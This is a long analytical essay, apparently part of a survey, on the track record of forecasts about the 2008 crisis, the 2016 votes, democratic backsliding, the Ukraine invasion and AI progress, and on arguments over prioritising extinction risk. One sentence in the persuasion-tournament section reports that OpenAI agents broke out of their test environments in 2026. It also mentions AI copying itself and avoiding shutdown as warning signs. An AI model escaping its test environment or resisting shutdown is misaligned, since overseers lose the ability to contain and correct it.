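Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

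A score on a single question means little, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Averages over many questions are more informative. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used them to pick out superforecasters from thousands of volunteers in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015.

The score barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones, even over a century. Suppose a disaster strikes once in a hundred years. A forecaster who says 0% every year averages 1/100 = 0.0100, while one who correctly says 1% every year averages (99 × 0.0001 + 0.9801)/100 = 0.0099.

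### The crash of 2008

Bostrom and Cirkovic cited one warning in their introduction, a forecast of a trillion-dollar collapse in asset prices. The collapse was one of 23 dangers in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2007* (2007), whose experts put its probability at the lower end of the 10 to 20% band, as AFP (2007) reported. The experts thought an oil price shock or a sharp slowdown in China was more likely, but expected each to cost less.

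The details were better than the number. The Forum's experts noted that house prices had doubled in real terms in most rich countries within ten years, and that many people feared a major correction. In one of their three scenarios for the years ahead, investors pull out of American assets and the housing bubble bursts. In another, a large hedge fund fails, lending dries up around the world, and the panic continues because traders' computer models do not adjust.

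The top cost band had no upper limit, however, so "more than $1 trillion" covered both a bad year on the stock market and the $6 trillion to $14 trillion that the United States eventually lost. The report also described the short-term outlook as good and quoted a forecast of healthy world growth from Citigroup, which had helped to produce it. Citigroup's managers evidently did not act on the warning, and the US government had to rescue the bank in November 2008.

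A few economists were more definite. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) identified twelve people who had publicly warned of the crisis before it began. Each had explained their reasoning, connected a fall in property prices to a recession, published the prediction themselves, and given some idea of timing. Dean Baker, who ran a think tank in Washington, wrote in 2006 that falling investment in housing would probably push the economy into recession. The economist Nouriel Roubini said in 2005 that American house prices were likely to fall by at least 30% in real terms within three years.

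Bezemer found that most of the twelve kept track of who owed money to whom, as an accountant would. Central banks' models mostly left these debts out. Suppose households earn $100 a year and borrow another $10, so they spend $110. If they borrow only $4 the next year, their spending falls to $104, a drop of more than 5%, even though their debt is still growing. The British economist Wynne Godley used this kind of reasoning to argue in 2006 that even a small slowdown in household borrowing would start a long period of weak growth before 2010. In April 2007 his colleagues at the Levy Economics Institute, a research centre in New York state, forecast that American growth would slow "almost to zero sometime between now and 2008", according to the institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*.

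This is good evidence that people could foresee a recession, but it does not show how reliable the method is. Bezemer looked for correct forecasts, so he did not count false alarms from people who reasoned the same way. He recognized this problem and argued that lucky guessers would not share a theory. That only partly answers it, because two of the twelve belonged to the Austrian school of economics, a tradition quite unlike Godley's. One of them, Kurt Richebächer, predicted in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", but house prices rose for another five years. The passages Bezemer quotes are also mainly about debt and house prices, and contain little about the run on short-term funding that turned the slump into a panic.

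Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), came closer to describing that. At a conference of central bankers in August 2005, he said new financial products might be making the system more fragile, and that a loss of confidence could freeze the market in which banks lend to one another. He recommended preparing for a downturn that was improbable but would be very costly. The IMF's duties include warning governments about financial trouble, but it did nothing with the speech except post it on its website.

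According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the organisation was still forecasting strong growth in April 2007, and in the summer of 2008 its managers thought the worst was over. The report attributes this more to the IMF's thinking and organisation than to a lack of data. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline banks and that rich countries would not have financial crises. The economic models they most admired treated money and finance only in a rudimentary way. The staff also felt uncomfortable contradicting the American and British authorities, who had more information and many highly qualified economists. Departments rarely shared what they knew, and nobody followed up when a team of IMF experts sketched in 2006 how a systemic crisis might unfold.

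Since 2001 the IMF had also regularly checked for countries at risk of a crisis, but only among emerging economies. Some senior staff said it would have been awkward to tell rich governments that they were on the list. In 2009 staff applied a new version of the check to rich countries, using figures available in 2006, and it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risk. Because staff designed this version after the crisis, the result is weaker evidence that the crisis could have been foreseen than it seems. But the danger in Iceland should have been clear without a model. Its banks had grown from about the size of the national economy in 2003 to almost ten times that size, yet in 2007 IMF staff called the country's prospects "enviable".

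Many prominent economists expected a different crisis, in which foreigners would stop lending to the United States and the dollar would plunge. This was also the IMF's main worry. In an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the historian Adam Tooze argues that the economists' warnings distracted attention from the real danger. When the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety.

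Most of the world's financial experts also missed the crisis, so it would be harsh to single out existential-risk researchers for failing to foresee it. But the watchdog's findings weaken the case for leaving finance to specialists. IMF economists had to consider their careers, colleagues and member governments when deciding whether to raise an alarm. Researchers in Oxford had none of these reasons to keep quiet, and Rajan's speech had been public for three years when they held their conference.

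### The Forum's other rankings

The World Economic Forum has published its list every year since, so we can check whether 2007 was typical. A contributor to the Forum's website reviewed the first eight years favourably in *How have global risks evolved?* (2015), writing on behalf of an insurer that helps produce the reports. The review credits the experts with foreseeing the asset price collapse and the rise in the oil price from $60 a barrel in early 2007 to $145 in July 2008. A hard landing in China was a top risk every year from 2007 to 2010 but did not happen.

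The Forum's later rankings look worse. *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), published in the month when China reported its first Covid-19 deaths, ranked infectious diseases tenth by impact and left them out of the ten likeliest risks. A year later they ranked first, as Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021) reported. For *The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), published that January, nearly 1,000 experts and leaders named environmental dangers as the five gravest risks of the coming decade. The summary of their answers did not mention war between states among the leading risks, and large majorities thought that international efforts to control weapons of mass destruction were established or effective. In February 2022, Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert. Armed conflict between states reached the top of the list only in January 2025,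 according to The Irish Times' *State-based armed conflict now ranks as biggest threat to global economy* (2025).

Respondents seem to rank highest whatever has recently been in the news. The scenarios have held up better than the rankings, perhaps because writing them required thinking through a sequence of events. The pandemic scenario of January 2007 begins with a new virus in Asia. Speculation spreads faster than facts, neighbouring countries close their borders, and conspiracy theorists blame ethnic minorities. A million people die within eleven months, and a partly effective vaccine arrives after about a year. Covid-19 reached a million confirmed deaths in about nine months, and the first vaccines arrived after about a year. The Forum called the spread of false information an "infodemic", thirteen years before the field's first long study of the problem.

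### The votes of 2016

Hardly any professional forecaster expected Britain to vote to leave the European Union in June 2016, or Donald Trump to win the American presidency that November. These are the approximate final probabilities:

| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Britain votes to leave | 23% | 0.59 |
| Betting markets on polling day | Britain votes to leave | 12–25% | 0.56–0.77 |
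| Betting markets | Trump wins | 20% | 0.64 |
| FiveThirtyEight (polling model) | Trump wins | 29% | 0.50 |
| New York Times (polling model) | Trump wins | 15% | 0.72 |
| Huffington Post (polling model) | Trump wins | 2% | 0.96 |
| Princeton Election Consortium (polling model) | Trump wins | 1% or less | 0.98 or more |

Superforecasters also favoured Hillary Clinton, by very roughly three to one. For the British vote, statisticians had few comparable referendums to build a model on, but the last polls were close to a tie. Someone who took them at face value and said 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the superforecasters or the markets. Most people who adjusted the polls wrongly assumed that undecided voters would choose the status quo at the last minute.

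The American models used nearly the same polls but combined them differently. Trump probably had to win several close states, such as Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Suppose he had a 20% chance in each. If the polling errors are unrelated, his chance of winning all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If one error affects all three equally, his chance is 20%. Nate Silver's model at FiveThirtyEight allowed for much larger shared errors than the most confident models did. Banks had made the same mistake as those confident models when they treated mortgage defaults as mostly independent.

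Anyone who gave Brexit a 23% chance and Trump a 29% chance, and treated the two as unrelated, implied a chance of about 7% that both would happen. That both did is mildly surprising, but it does not show that the forecasters were incompetent. The forecasts of 1% and 2% are harder to defend. A probability of 25% was a useful warning to anyone who had to prepare for either result. Many companies and officials, including the British government, seem to have treated it as if the event would not happen, and the government had made few plans for leaving the EU.

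The rise of populism was easier to foresee than the results of particular votes. In January 2007, the World Economic Forum wrote that populist sentiment was "set to increase" in Europe and the United States. That was nine years before the 2016 votes, and it gave no reason to expect any specific result.

### What political scientists expected of democracy

Specialists quickly noticed the decline of Hungary's democracy. By the end of 2011, Kim Lane Scheppele, a legal scholar at Princeton, was explaining how Orbán's new constitution and election law would entrench his party. Her warnings were specific and early enough for European governments to respond, and existential-risk researchers could have read them too. Opinion was more divided on whether democracy was declining worldwide. As late as January 2015, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way published an article called *The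 Myth of Democratic Recession*.

Few scholars seem to have asked before 2016 whether American democracy might break down. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who regularly survey their colleagues about American democracy, ran its first survey in February 2017. In a separate survey that spring by Michael Miller of George Washington University, experts on democracy estimated about an 11% chance of a breakdown within four years. Trump tried to overturn the 2020 election and failed, which is roughly consistent with a risk that was neither negligible nor high.

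Bright Line Watch's experts scored American democracy at 67 out of 100 after the November 2024 election and at 55 the following February, within weeks of the new administration taking office. The drop suggests that the experts react quickly to events, not that they predict them. It was therefore normal for existential-risk researchers to be slow to recognize democratic decline in the United States, but not in Hungary and other early cases.

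### The weeks before the invasion

American intelligence agencies gave the clearest warning in any of the five cases. In early December 2021, officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive against Ukraine in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022, President Biden said he was convinced Putin had decided to invade and that Kyiv would be a target. Russia attacked six days later.

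Other people were less sure:

- **Scholars.** Between mid-December and late January, researchers at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, asked American specialists in international relations whether Russia would use further military force against Ukraine within a year. A little over half said yes, about a fifth said no, and the rest did not know.
- **Forecasting platforms.** On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast thousands of questions, the crowd thought an invasion less likely than not for much of the winter, and by mid-February thought it probable.
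- **Superforecasters.** The professionals at Good Judgment, Tetlock's forecasting company, seem to have moved more slowly than the Metaculus crowd.
- **Allied governments.** French intelligence thought that an invasion would cost Russia too much and that Putin had other options. Ukraine's own president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly played down the danger in January.

The forecasts differed mostly because each group used a different kind of evidence. Invasions on this scale are rare, so a forecaster who starts from past frequencies begins with a low probability. American officials had satellite images and secret information about Russian plans. They released some of their conclusions but little of the proof, and people who remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had reason to doubt those conclusions. The French reasoned from what would be sensible for Russia. They correctly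 judged that an invasion would hurt Russia badly, but wrongly concluded that Putin would not order one.

The same officials were badly wrong about what would follow. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American military officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion. Metaculus forecasters also thought in the first days of the war that Russia would probably take the city by April, but by then the Russian army had retreated from the area. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate that he had doubted Ukraine's will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. Analysts can count tanks in satellite images, but they can't tell from the images whether soldiers and civilians will resist. Governments that expected a quick defeat had less reason to send heavy weapons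 beforehand.

Clare's estimate of 15 February was about a different kind of war. Existential-risk researchers did no worse here than most forecasters, and nobody without secret information did as well as the American government.

### Test scores and milestones in AI

The field put more effort into forecasting AI than into anything else, and it funded much of the evidence about how well people forecast it. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or beating the best players of a video game. Scott Alexander checked their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers had guessed too early about as often as too late, and had named the right year for AI to write a high school history essay.

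Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. This time nine milestones had come, or soon came, earlier than the researchers' median answer. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. They expected five abilities to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT showed all five about three months later. They even gave future dates for things that had already happened. For example, they expected a machine to beat top poker players in 2027, though one had done so in 2019.

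Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable: a few for something easy, five or ten for something harder, and about fifty for something very hard. This habit would produce good forecasts in 2016 and bad ones in 2022 even if people's knowledge hadn't changed. Question wording also affected the answers a great deal. In 2016 the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061, but when Grace asked about automating every occupation, it was 2138.

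Superforecasters did no better. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had them predict the best scores that AI would reach on two tests by June 2022. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence compared their answers with the results:

| Test | Best score when the test was new | Superforecasters' prediction for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 44% | 57% | 68% |
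| MATH (problems from school mathematics contests) | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt, who helped write both tests, had expected even slower progress on MATH than they did. A year later he forecast the scores for July 2023, and the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. His improvement suggests that people can learn to forecast this kind of progress after a few surprises.

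### The Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the field's beliefs with those of outsiders with good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran it from June to October 2022 (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in nuclear weapons, biology, AI or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could win money both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

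In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe (the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years) by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Participants at the Oxford conference in 2008 had put the chance of extinction at 19%.

The two groups also ranked the dangers differently. The first two columns of figures give the chance of extinction by 2100. The last gives Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, which are for any existential catastrophe within a century:

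| Danger | Superforecasters | Specialists in that danger | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% | 0.1% |

All three ranked AI as the greatest risk. But superforecasters considered nuclear war seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens, while Ord considered it about a thirtieth as dangerous. The field's low spending on nuclear risk would be harder to justify on the superforecasters' estimates than on Ord's.

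The specialists were not independent of the field, since about 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Around half the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the specialists who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Tournament participants were probably less easily swayed by the answer format, but nobody had tested how much less.

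Four months of discussion and the offer of money changed few minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Josh Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a second attempt in the spring of 2023 with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

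The two groups disagreed partly about timing. Their forecasts for a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. They said they would worry more if, for example, independent testers found before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 partly met this condition.

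### Checking the near-term answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Participants again underestimated AI. On four measures of progress, three of them test scores, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. The researchers in Grace's 2016 survey had not expected machines to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, until 2051.

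The tournament's AI results favour the specialists, but less strongly than four separate successes would, because the very fast improvement of language models decided most of the results. Both groups also greatly underestimated cost, expecting the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

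Participants were too optimistic on other subjects. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was about 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual forecast.

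The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run views, and accurate participants were about as worried about extinction as inaccurate ones. This is expected, given the arithmetic of rare events. It also limits what the superforecasters' low estimates can prove, since superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two.

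### Who gave a usable warning

Most of the successful forecasts were incomplete as warnings for people to act on, because they did not include both what was likely to go wrong and roughly when. Several of the best came from people who were describing a mechanism and not trying to predict when something would happen.

| Development | Who foresaw it | How early | Specific enough to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|
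| Housing crash and recession | Bezemer's twelve analysts | One to seven years | Partly. They had the cause and the result but mostly loose dates |
| Freeze in lending between banks | Rajan | Three years | Yes for regulators, who could have checked banks' short-term funding |
| Collapse in asset prices | World Economic Forum | Twenty months before Lehman failed | Barely. It was one of 23 risks, with no upper limit on the cost |
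| Pandemic made worse by rumours | World Economic Forum | Thirteen years | Yes for preparation, no for timing |
| Brexit and Trump's first victory | Nobody in the comparison gave either better than even odds | Days | Enough to make plans for both results |
| Hungary's democratic decline | Scheppele and other specialists | While it was still under way | Yes |
| Decline of American democracy | Some scholars, who gave about 11% to a breakdown | From 2017 | No |
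| Invasion of Ukraine | American intelligence agencies | About twelve weeks in public | Yes on the attack, wrong on how long Kyiv would hold out |
| Fast progress in language models | Nobody in the 2021 contest, and specialists more than superforecasters in 2022 | Up to three years | No, since even specialists thought the actual results unlikely |

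## Whether the focus on extinction hid lesser disasters

One explanation for the field's misses is that people who worry about human extinction have little attention left for smaller disasters. The financial crisis, the political effects of social media, democratic backsliding and the war in Ukraine were all mid-severity disruptions. But researchers had an argument for concentrating on extinction, so this explanation is a criticism of them only if that argument was bad or they applied it badly.

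### The case for putting extinction first

In 2013 Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave the fullest version of the argument. It has four premises:

1. **Future lives count as much as present ones.** A good life has the same value whenever someone lives it, and two such lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. **The future could be very long.** If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there are 10^9 × 10^9 / 100 = 10^16 lives to come. Bostrom considered this a low figure, since it leaves out space travel.
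3. **Extinction would prevent all of these lives, and lesser disasters would not.** Bostrom quoted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second ends history.
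4. **An uncertain benefit counts in proportion to its probability.** A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth as much as saving ten for certain.

If 10^16 lives are at stake, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, has an expected benefit of 10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8, or 100 million lives. That is a hundred times the benefit of a project certain to save a million people.

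This supports maxipok, a rule of thumb Bostrom had already proposed in 2002, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He meant it for people who want to help humanity as a whole, and accepted that there are other moral aims. He thought such generosity was too scarce to use on "a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

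Work on recovery gives the argument some support. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people, leaving 800,000 alive. Extinction still seems fairly unlikely as a direct result, partly because survivors of a temporary change in climate could return to ordinary farming within about ten years. In 2002 Bostrom also pointed out that people had learned to manage familiar disasters by trial and error, which is impossible with extinction.

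Following maxipok carefully still requires thinking about lesser disasters. Bostrom wrote in the 2013 article that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its effect on total existential risk, for better or worse, than for the lives themselves. The same reasoning applies to a slump or a war. Researchers overlook lesser disasters only if they take a shortcut and ask whether an event could wipe out humanity by itself. Bostrom also noted that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with extinction, although his definition was wider.

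### Two objections to the rule

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people have overestimated the value of reducing existential risk. Bostrom's calculation assumes that humanity, once past the present danger, will survive for the whole billion years. If every century instead carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect about nine more centuries (0.9/0.1), and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to ten. At a billion lives a century, that would gain a billion lives. Cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point would gain about 100 lives, not 100 million.

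Bostrom thought the risk would probably become very low once people had colonies in space and few dangerous technologies left to discover. The enormous numbers therefore depend on the belief that the present is unusually dangerous and that later periods will be far safer. People who doubt this have much less reason to put extinction ahead of everything else.

The other objection comes from people who agree that the far future matters most. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the Oxford group Forethought, gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would be more authoritarian and would make the future 5% worse for ever. If the better future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the world government is still the better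 choice, because the rule counts only the odds of catastrophe.

According to the essay, the rule works only if nearly all possible futures are either almost worthless or close to the best possible. That seems doubtful, since a permanent dictator could produce a future of almost any value. This matters for lesser disasters because some of them change laws and institutions, which AI or a world government could then make permanent. A disaster that never threatened anyone's survival could therefore make the whole future worse.

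### Hanson's power law

There is also an argument for concentrating on giant disasters that gives future generations no special weight. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the manuscript of his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, started from the observation that many kinds of disaster seem to follow a power law. The chance that a disaster has a severity above s is

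P(S > s) = k s^−α

where k is a constant and α, the exponent, measures how fast large events become rare. Hanson collected exponents from other people's research. Windstorms have an exponent of 12 for energy, so gigantic ones practically never happen. For deaths, terrorist attacks have 1.4, wars and earthquakes 0.41, and measles and whooping cough 0.26.

Take an exponent of 0.4 and disasters that kill between 100,000 and 10 billion people. A disaster ten times as large is 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as rare. Each tenfold band therefore contributes about four times as many expected deaths as the band below it. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the exponent is higher:

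| Deaths in one disaster | Share of disasters, exponent 0.4 | Share of expected deaths, exponent 0.4 | Share of expected deaths, exponent 0.53 | Share of expected deaths, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million | 61% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 20% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 24% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 20% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 9.6% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 20% |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3.8% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
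| 1 billion to 10 billion | 1.5% | 75% | 66% | 20% |

With an exponent of 0.4, half of these disasters kill fewer than about 550,000 people, but the average death toll is 67 million. Someone who prepares for the typical disaster will miss nearly all of the expected harm. Hanson concluded that anyone willing to spend anything on preventing wars should spend the most on preventing the very largest.

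Hanson's sources for these exponents include a 2003 article by the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman on the size of wars. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and estimated an exponent of about 0.53. Using this estimate lowers the largest band's share of expected deaths from 75% to 66%, so Hanson's conclusion still holds. Lesser wars would matter as much as giant ones only if the exponent were 1, about twice Clauset's estimate. At 1.4, Hanson's figure for terrorism, the smallest band has 61% of the expected deaths and the largest 1.5%.

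The data are a bigger problem than the exponent, because disasters that kill a billion or more people account for three-quarters of the expected deaths, and none has been recorded. If disasters could not kill more than 100 million people, the average toll would fall from 67 million to 4.4 million. Hanson warned that the exponents hold only for the range of the data, and that other curves might fit better.

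Hanson also showed that the estimated chance of extinction can change by a factor of about 3,000 depending on how one extends the curve. If every war large enough on the power law to kill everyone did so, his figures imply about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. But some people are better protected because they live far away or have supplies, which Hanson allowed for with the formula 1/D = 1/S + 1/T, where S is the death toll the power law gives, T is the total population and D is the number who die. When S equals T, half of humanity dies, and when S is ten times T, about 91% does. With this formula, the yearly chance of extinction falls to less than 1 in 3 million. Data on past wars can't show which version is closer to the truth.

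### When a small disaster raises the odds of a large one

The table puts each disaster in a band according to its own death toll, so a small war that leads to a large one still counts as a small war. Hanson recognised this problem, writing that large wars and plagues often start as small events that go wrong, so preventing the small ones may be the best way to prevent the large ones. He also gave examples of measures that help with small disasters but make large ones worse. Advice to stay put is usually right during a small fire in a tall building, but people died at the World Trade Center because they followed it. Letting countries have nuclear weapons may prevent small wars but encourage large ones.

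The Second World War is the clearest example of a lesser disaster that created the risk of a greater one. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, apart from the very rare impact of a large asteroid or comet, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. He classed the world wars, the second of which killed about 3% of humanity, among the "ripples" that did not affect humanity's long-term fate. Yet the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, mainly because it feared that Germany would build them first, and those weapons started the study of existential risk.

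A simple calculation can include such effects. Let p be the probability of a disruption during this century, and let it raise the century's existential risk from r₀ to r₁. The disruption then adds p × (r₁ − r₀) to the total. As an illustration, take a disruption with a 60% chance of happening, which lifts the risk from 10% to 11%:

0.6 × (11% − 10%) = 0.6 percentage points

Ord estimated that all natural existential risks, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, add up to about 0.01% a century. The disruption adds sixty times as much, even if it never kills anyone directly. To match the natural risks, it would only have to raise the total from 10% to about 10.02%.

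These inputs are invented, but they show what a list of separate dangers leaves out. Someone who ranks dangers by direct deaths will put this disruption near the bottom, but someone using maxipok should put it near the top. With these inputs, cutting the chance of the disruption from 60% to 59% would do as much good by maxipok as eliminating every natural danger.

### How lesser disasters might add up

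Several researchers have tried to explain how an ordinary disruption could raise existential risk. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter they first presented at a Cambridge conference in 2016, borrowed a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an event that can cause harm, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do harm, such as badly built houses, and exposure is the contact between the two, such as those houses standing near a fault. Risk is the product of all three, so halving a society's vulnerability lowers the risk as much as halving the hazard. A minor hazard can also bring down a society that is already weak. Past civilisations often declined slowly through many connected troubles, which is why Liu and colleagues call such an end "boring".

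They sorted vulnerabilities partly by what people did or failed to do. Some come from omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids. Others come from negligence. For example, farmers around the world rely on the same few staple crops, so a single engineered plant disease could ruin harvests in many countries. The models that banks shared in 2008 would belong here too. Some vulnerabilities are deliberate, as when an intelligence agency keeps quiet about a flaw in power station software so that it can use the flaw against a rival.

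This approach makes more remedies available, since a government can strengthen its institutions without knowing which hazard will come. But nobody has measured the three terms on a common scale, so the formula can't be used to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on crops or software. Liu and colleagues also accept that the approach adds little for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics accident that makes the Earth uninhabitable.

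In *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, a recorded talk, the lawyer Karin Kuhlemann (2019) said that "sexy" risks get more money and attention, while people ignore "unsexy" ones, play them down or describe them as something else. *a gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting* explains that sexy risks are neat to study and involve technology, whereas unsexy ones develop gradually and come from human behaviour. Kuhlemann blamed the neglect on complex causes, a tendency to get used to slow change, and human conceit.

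Her main example, in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2019), was overpopulation. This was an unfortunate choice, because birth rates have fallen in most of the world and the United Nations expects the population to peak this century. Democratic backsliding suits her account better. In Hungary the government made one legal change after another, and no single day looked like the end of democracy. But almost any neglected danger can look unsexy afterwards, which weakens the theory. Testing it would require classifying the dangers before seeing which ones researchers had ignored.

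Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, gave the most detailed account. The group includes Sandberg, so this is no longer only a criticism from outside the old Oxford institute. They distinguish four ways in which the world's connected economies and societies add to the danger:

- **Hazards.** People create many of the worst ones, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, because it pays some company or government to do so.
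- **Amplification.** A hazard can do far more damage than its direct impact. In 2021 one container ship stuck in the Suez Canal cost billions of dollars in lost trade.
- **Vulnerability.** It has probably grown, because countries depend more on one another, on fewer suppliers and on technology that no single person fully understands.
- **Latent risk.** Some dangers become active only after something else has gone wrong. If governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and a war stopped the spraying, temperatures would jump.

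To explain why closer connections can be dangerous, Arnscheidt and colleagues repeat a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Banks in 2007 were in a similar position, because spreading mortgage losses among many investors protected each from small shocks but exposed all of them to a large one.

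Latent risk is the strongest challenge to Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% and one that kills everyone. After a collapse, survivors might find it hard to industrialise again because people have already burned most of the easily reached coal and oil. Metals would be easier to get, since survivors could salvage them from the ruins. Small, scattered groups might also fail to cooperate well enough to maintain their population. A disaster that looked recoverable could then turn out to be permanent. Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that all of this is speculative. They also say that nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities, so their work does not supply numbers for the risk-factor calculation.

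Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applied similar ideas to AI. She contrasted a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one extremely capable system suddenly takes over, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In her example, set in 2040, automation has removed almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People no longer trust any source of news, so governments can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

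Kasirzadeh pointed out that Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" excludes slow accumulation. The criticism is fair to the definition but less fair to Ord's book, which also discusses risk factors. She answered the objection that past collapses did not end humanity by saying that the modern world is much more connected, as Covid-19 showed. This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why nobody could recover from it. Her scenario also needs a very large attack to start the collapse, so it is less gradual than her argument suggests. Her argument is most persuasive as an account of how weaker AI could leave governments unable to control stronger AI.

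These ideas have spread further than the research that would test them. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report by the United Nations disaster office on hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes when they combine with certain vulnerabilities. But Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues write in *global systemic risk* that researchers still typically study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately.

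### Three replies from the defenders

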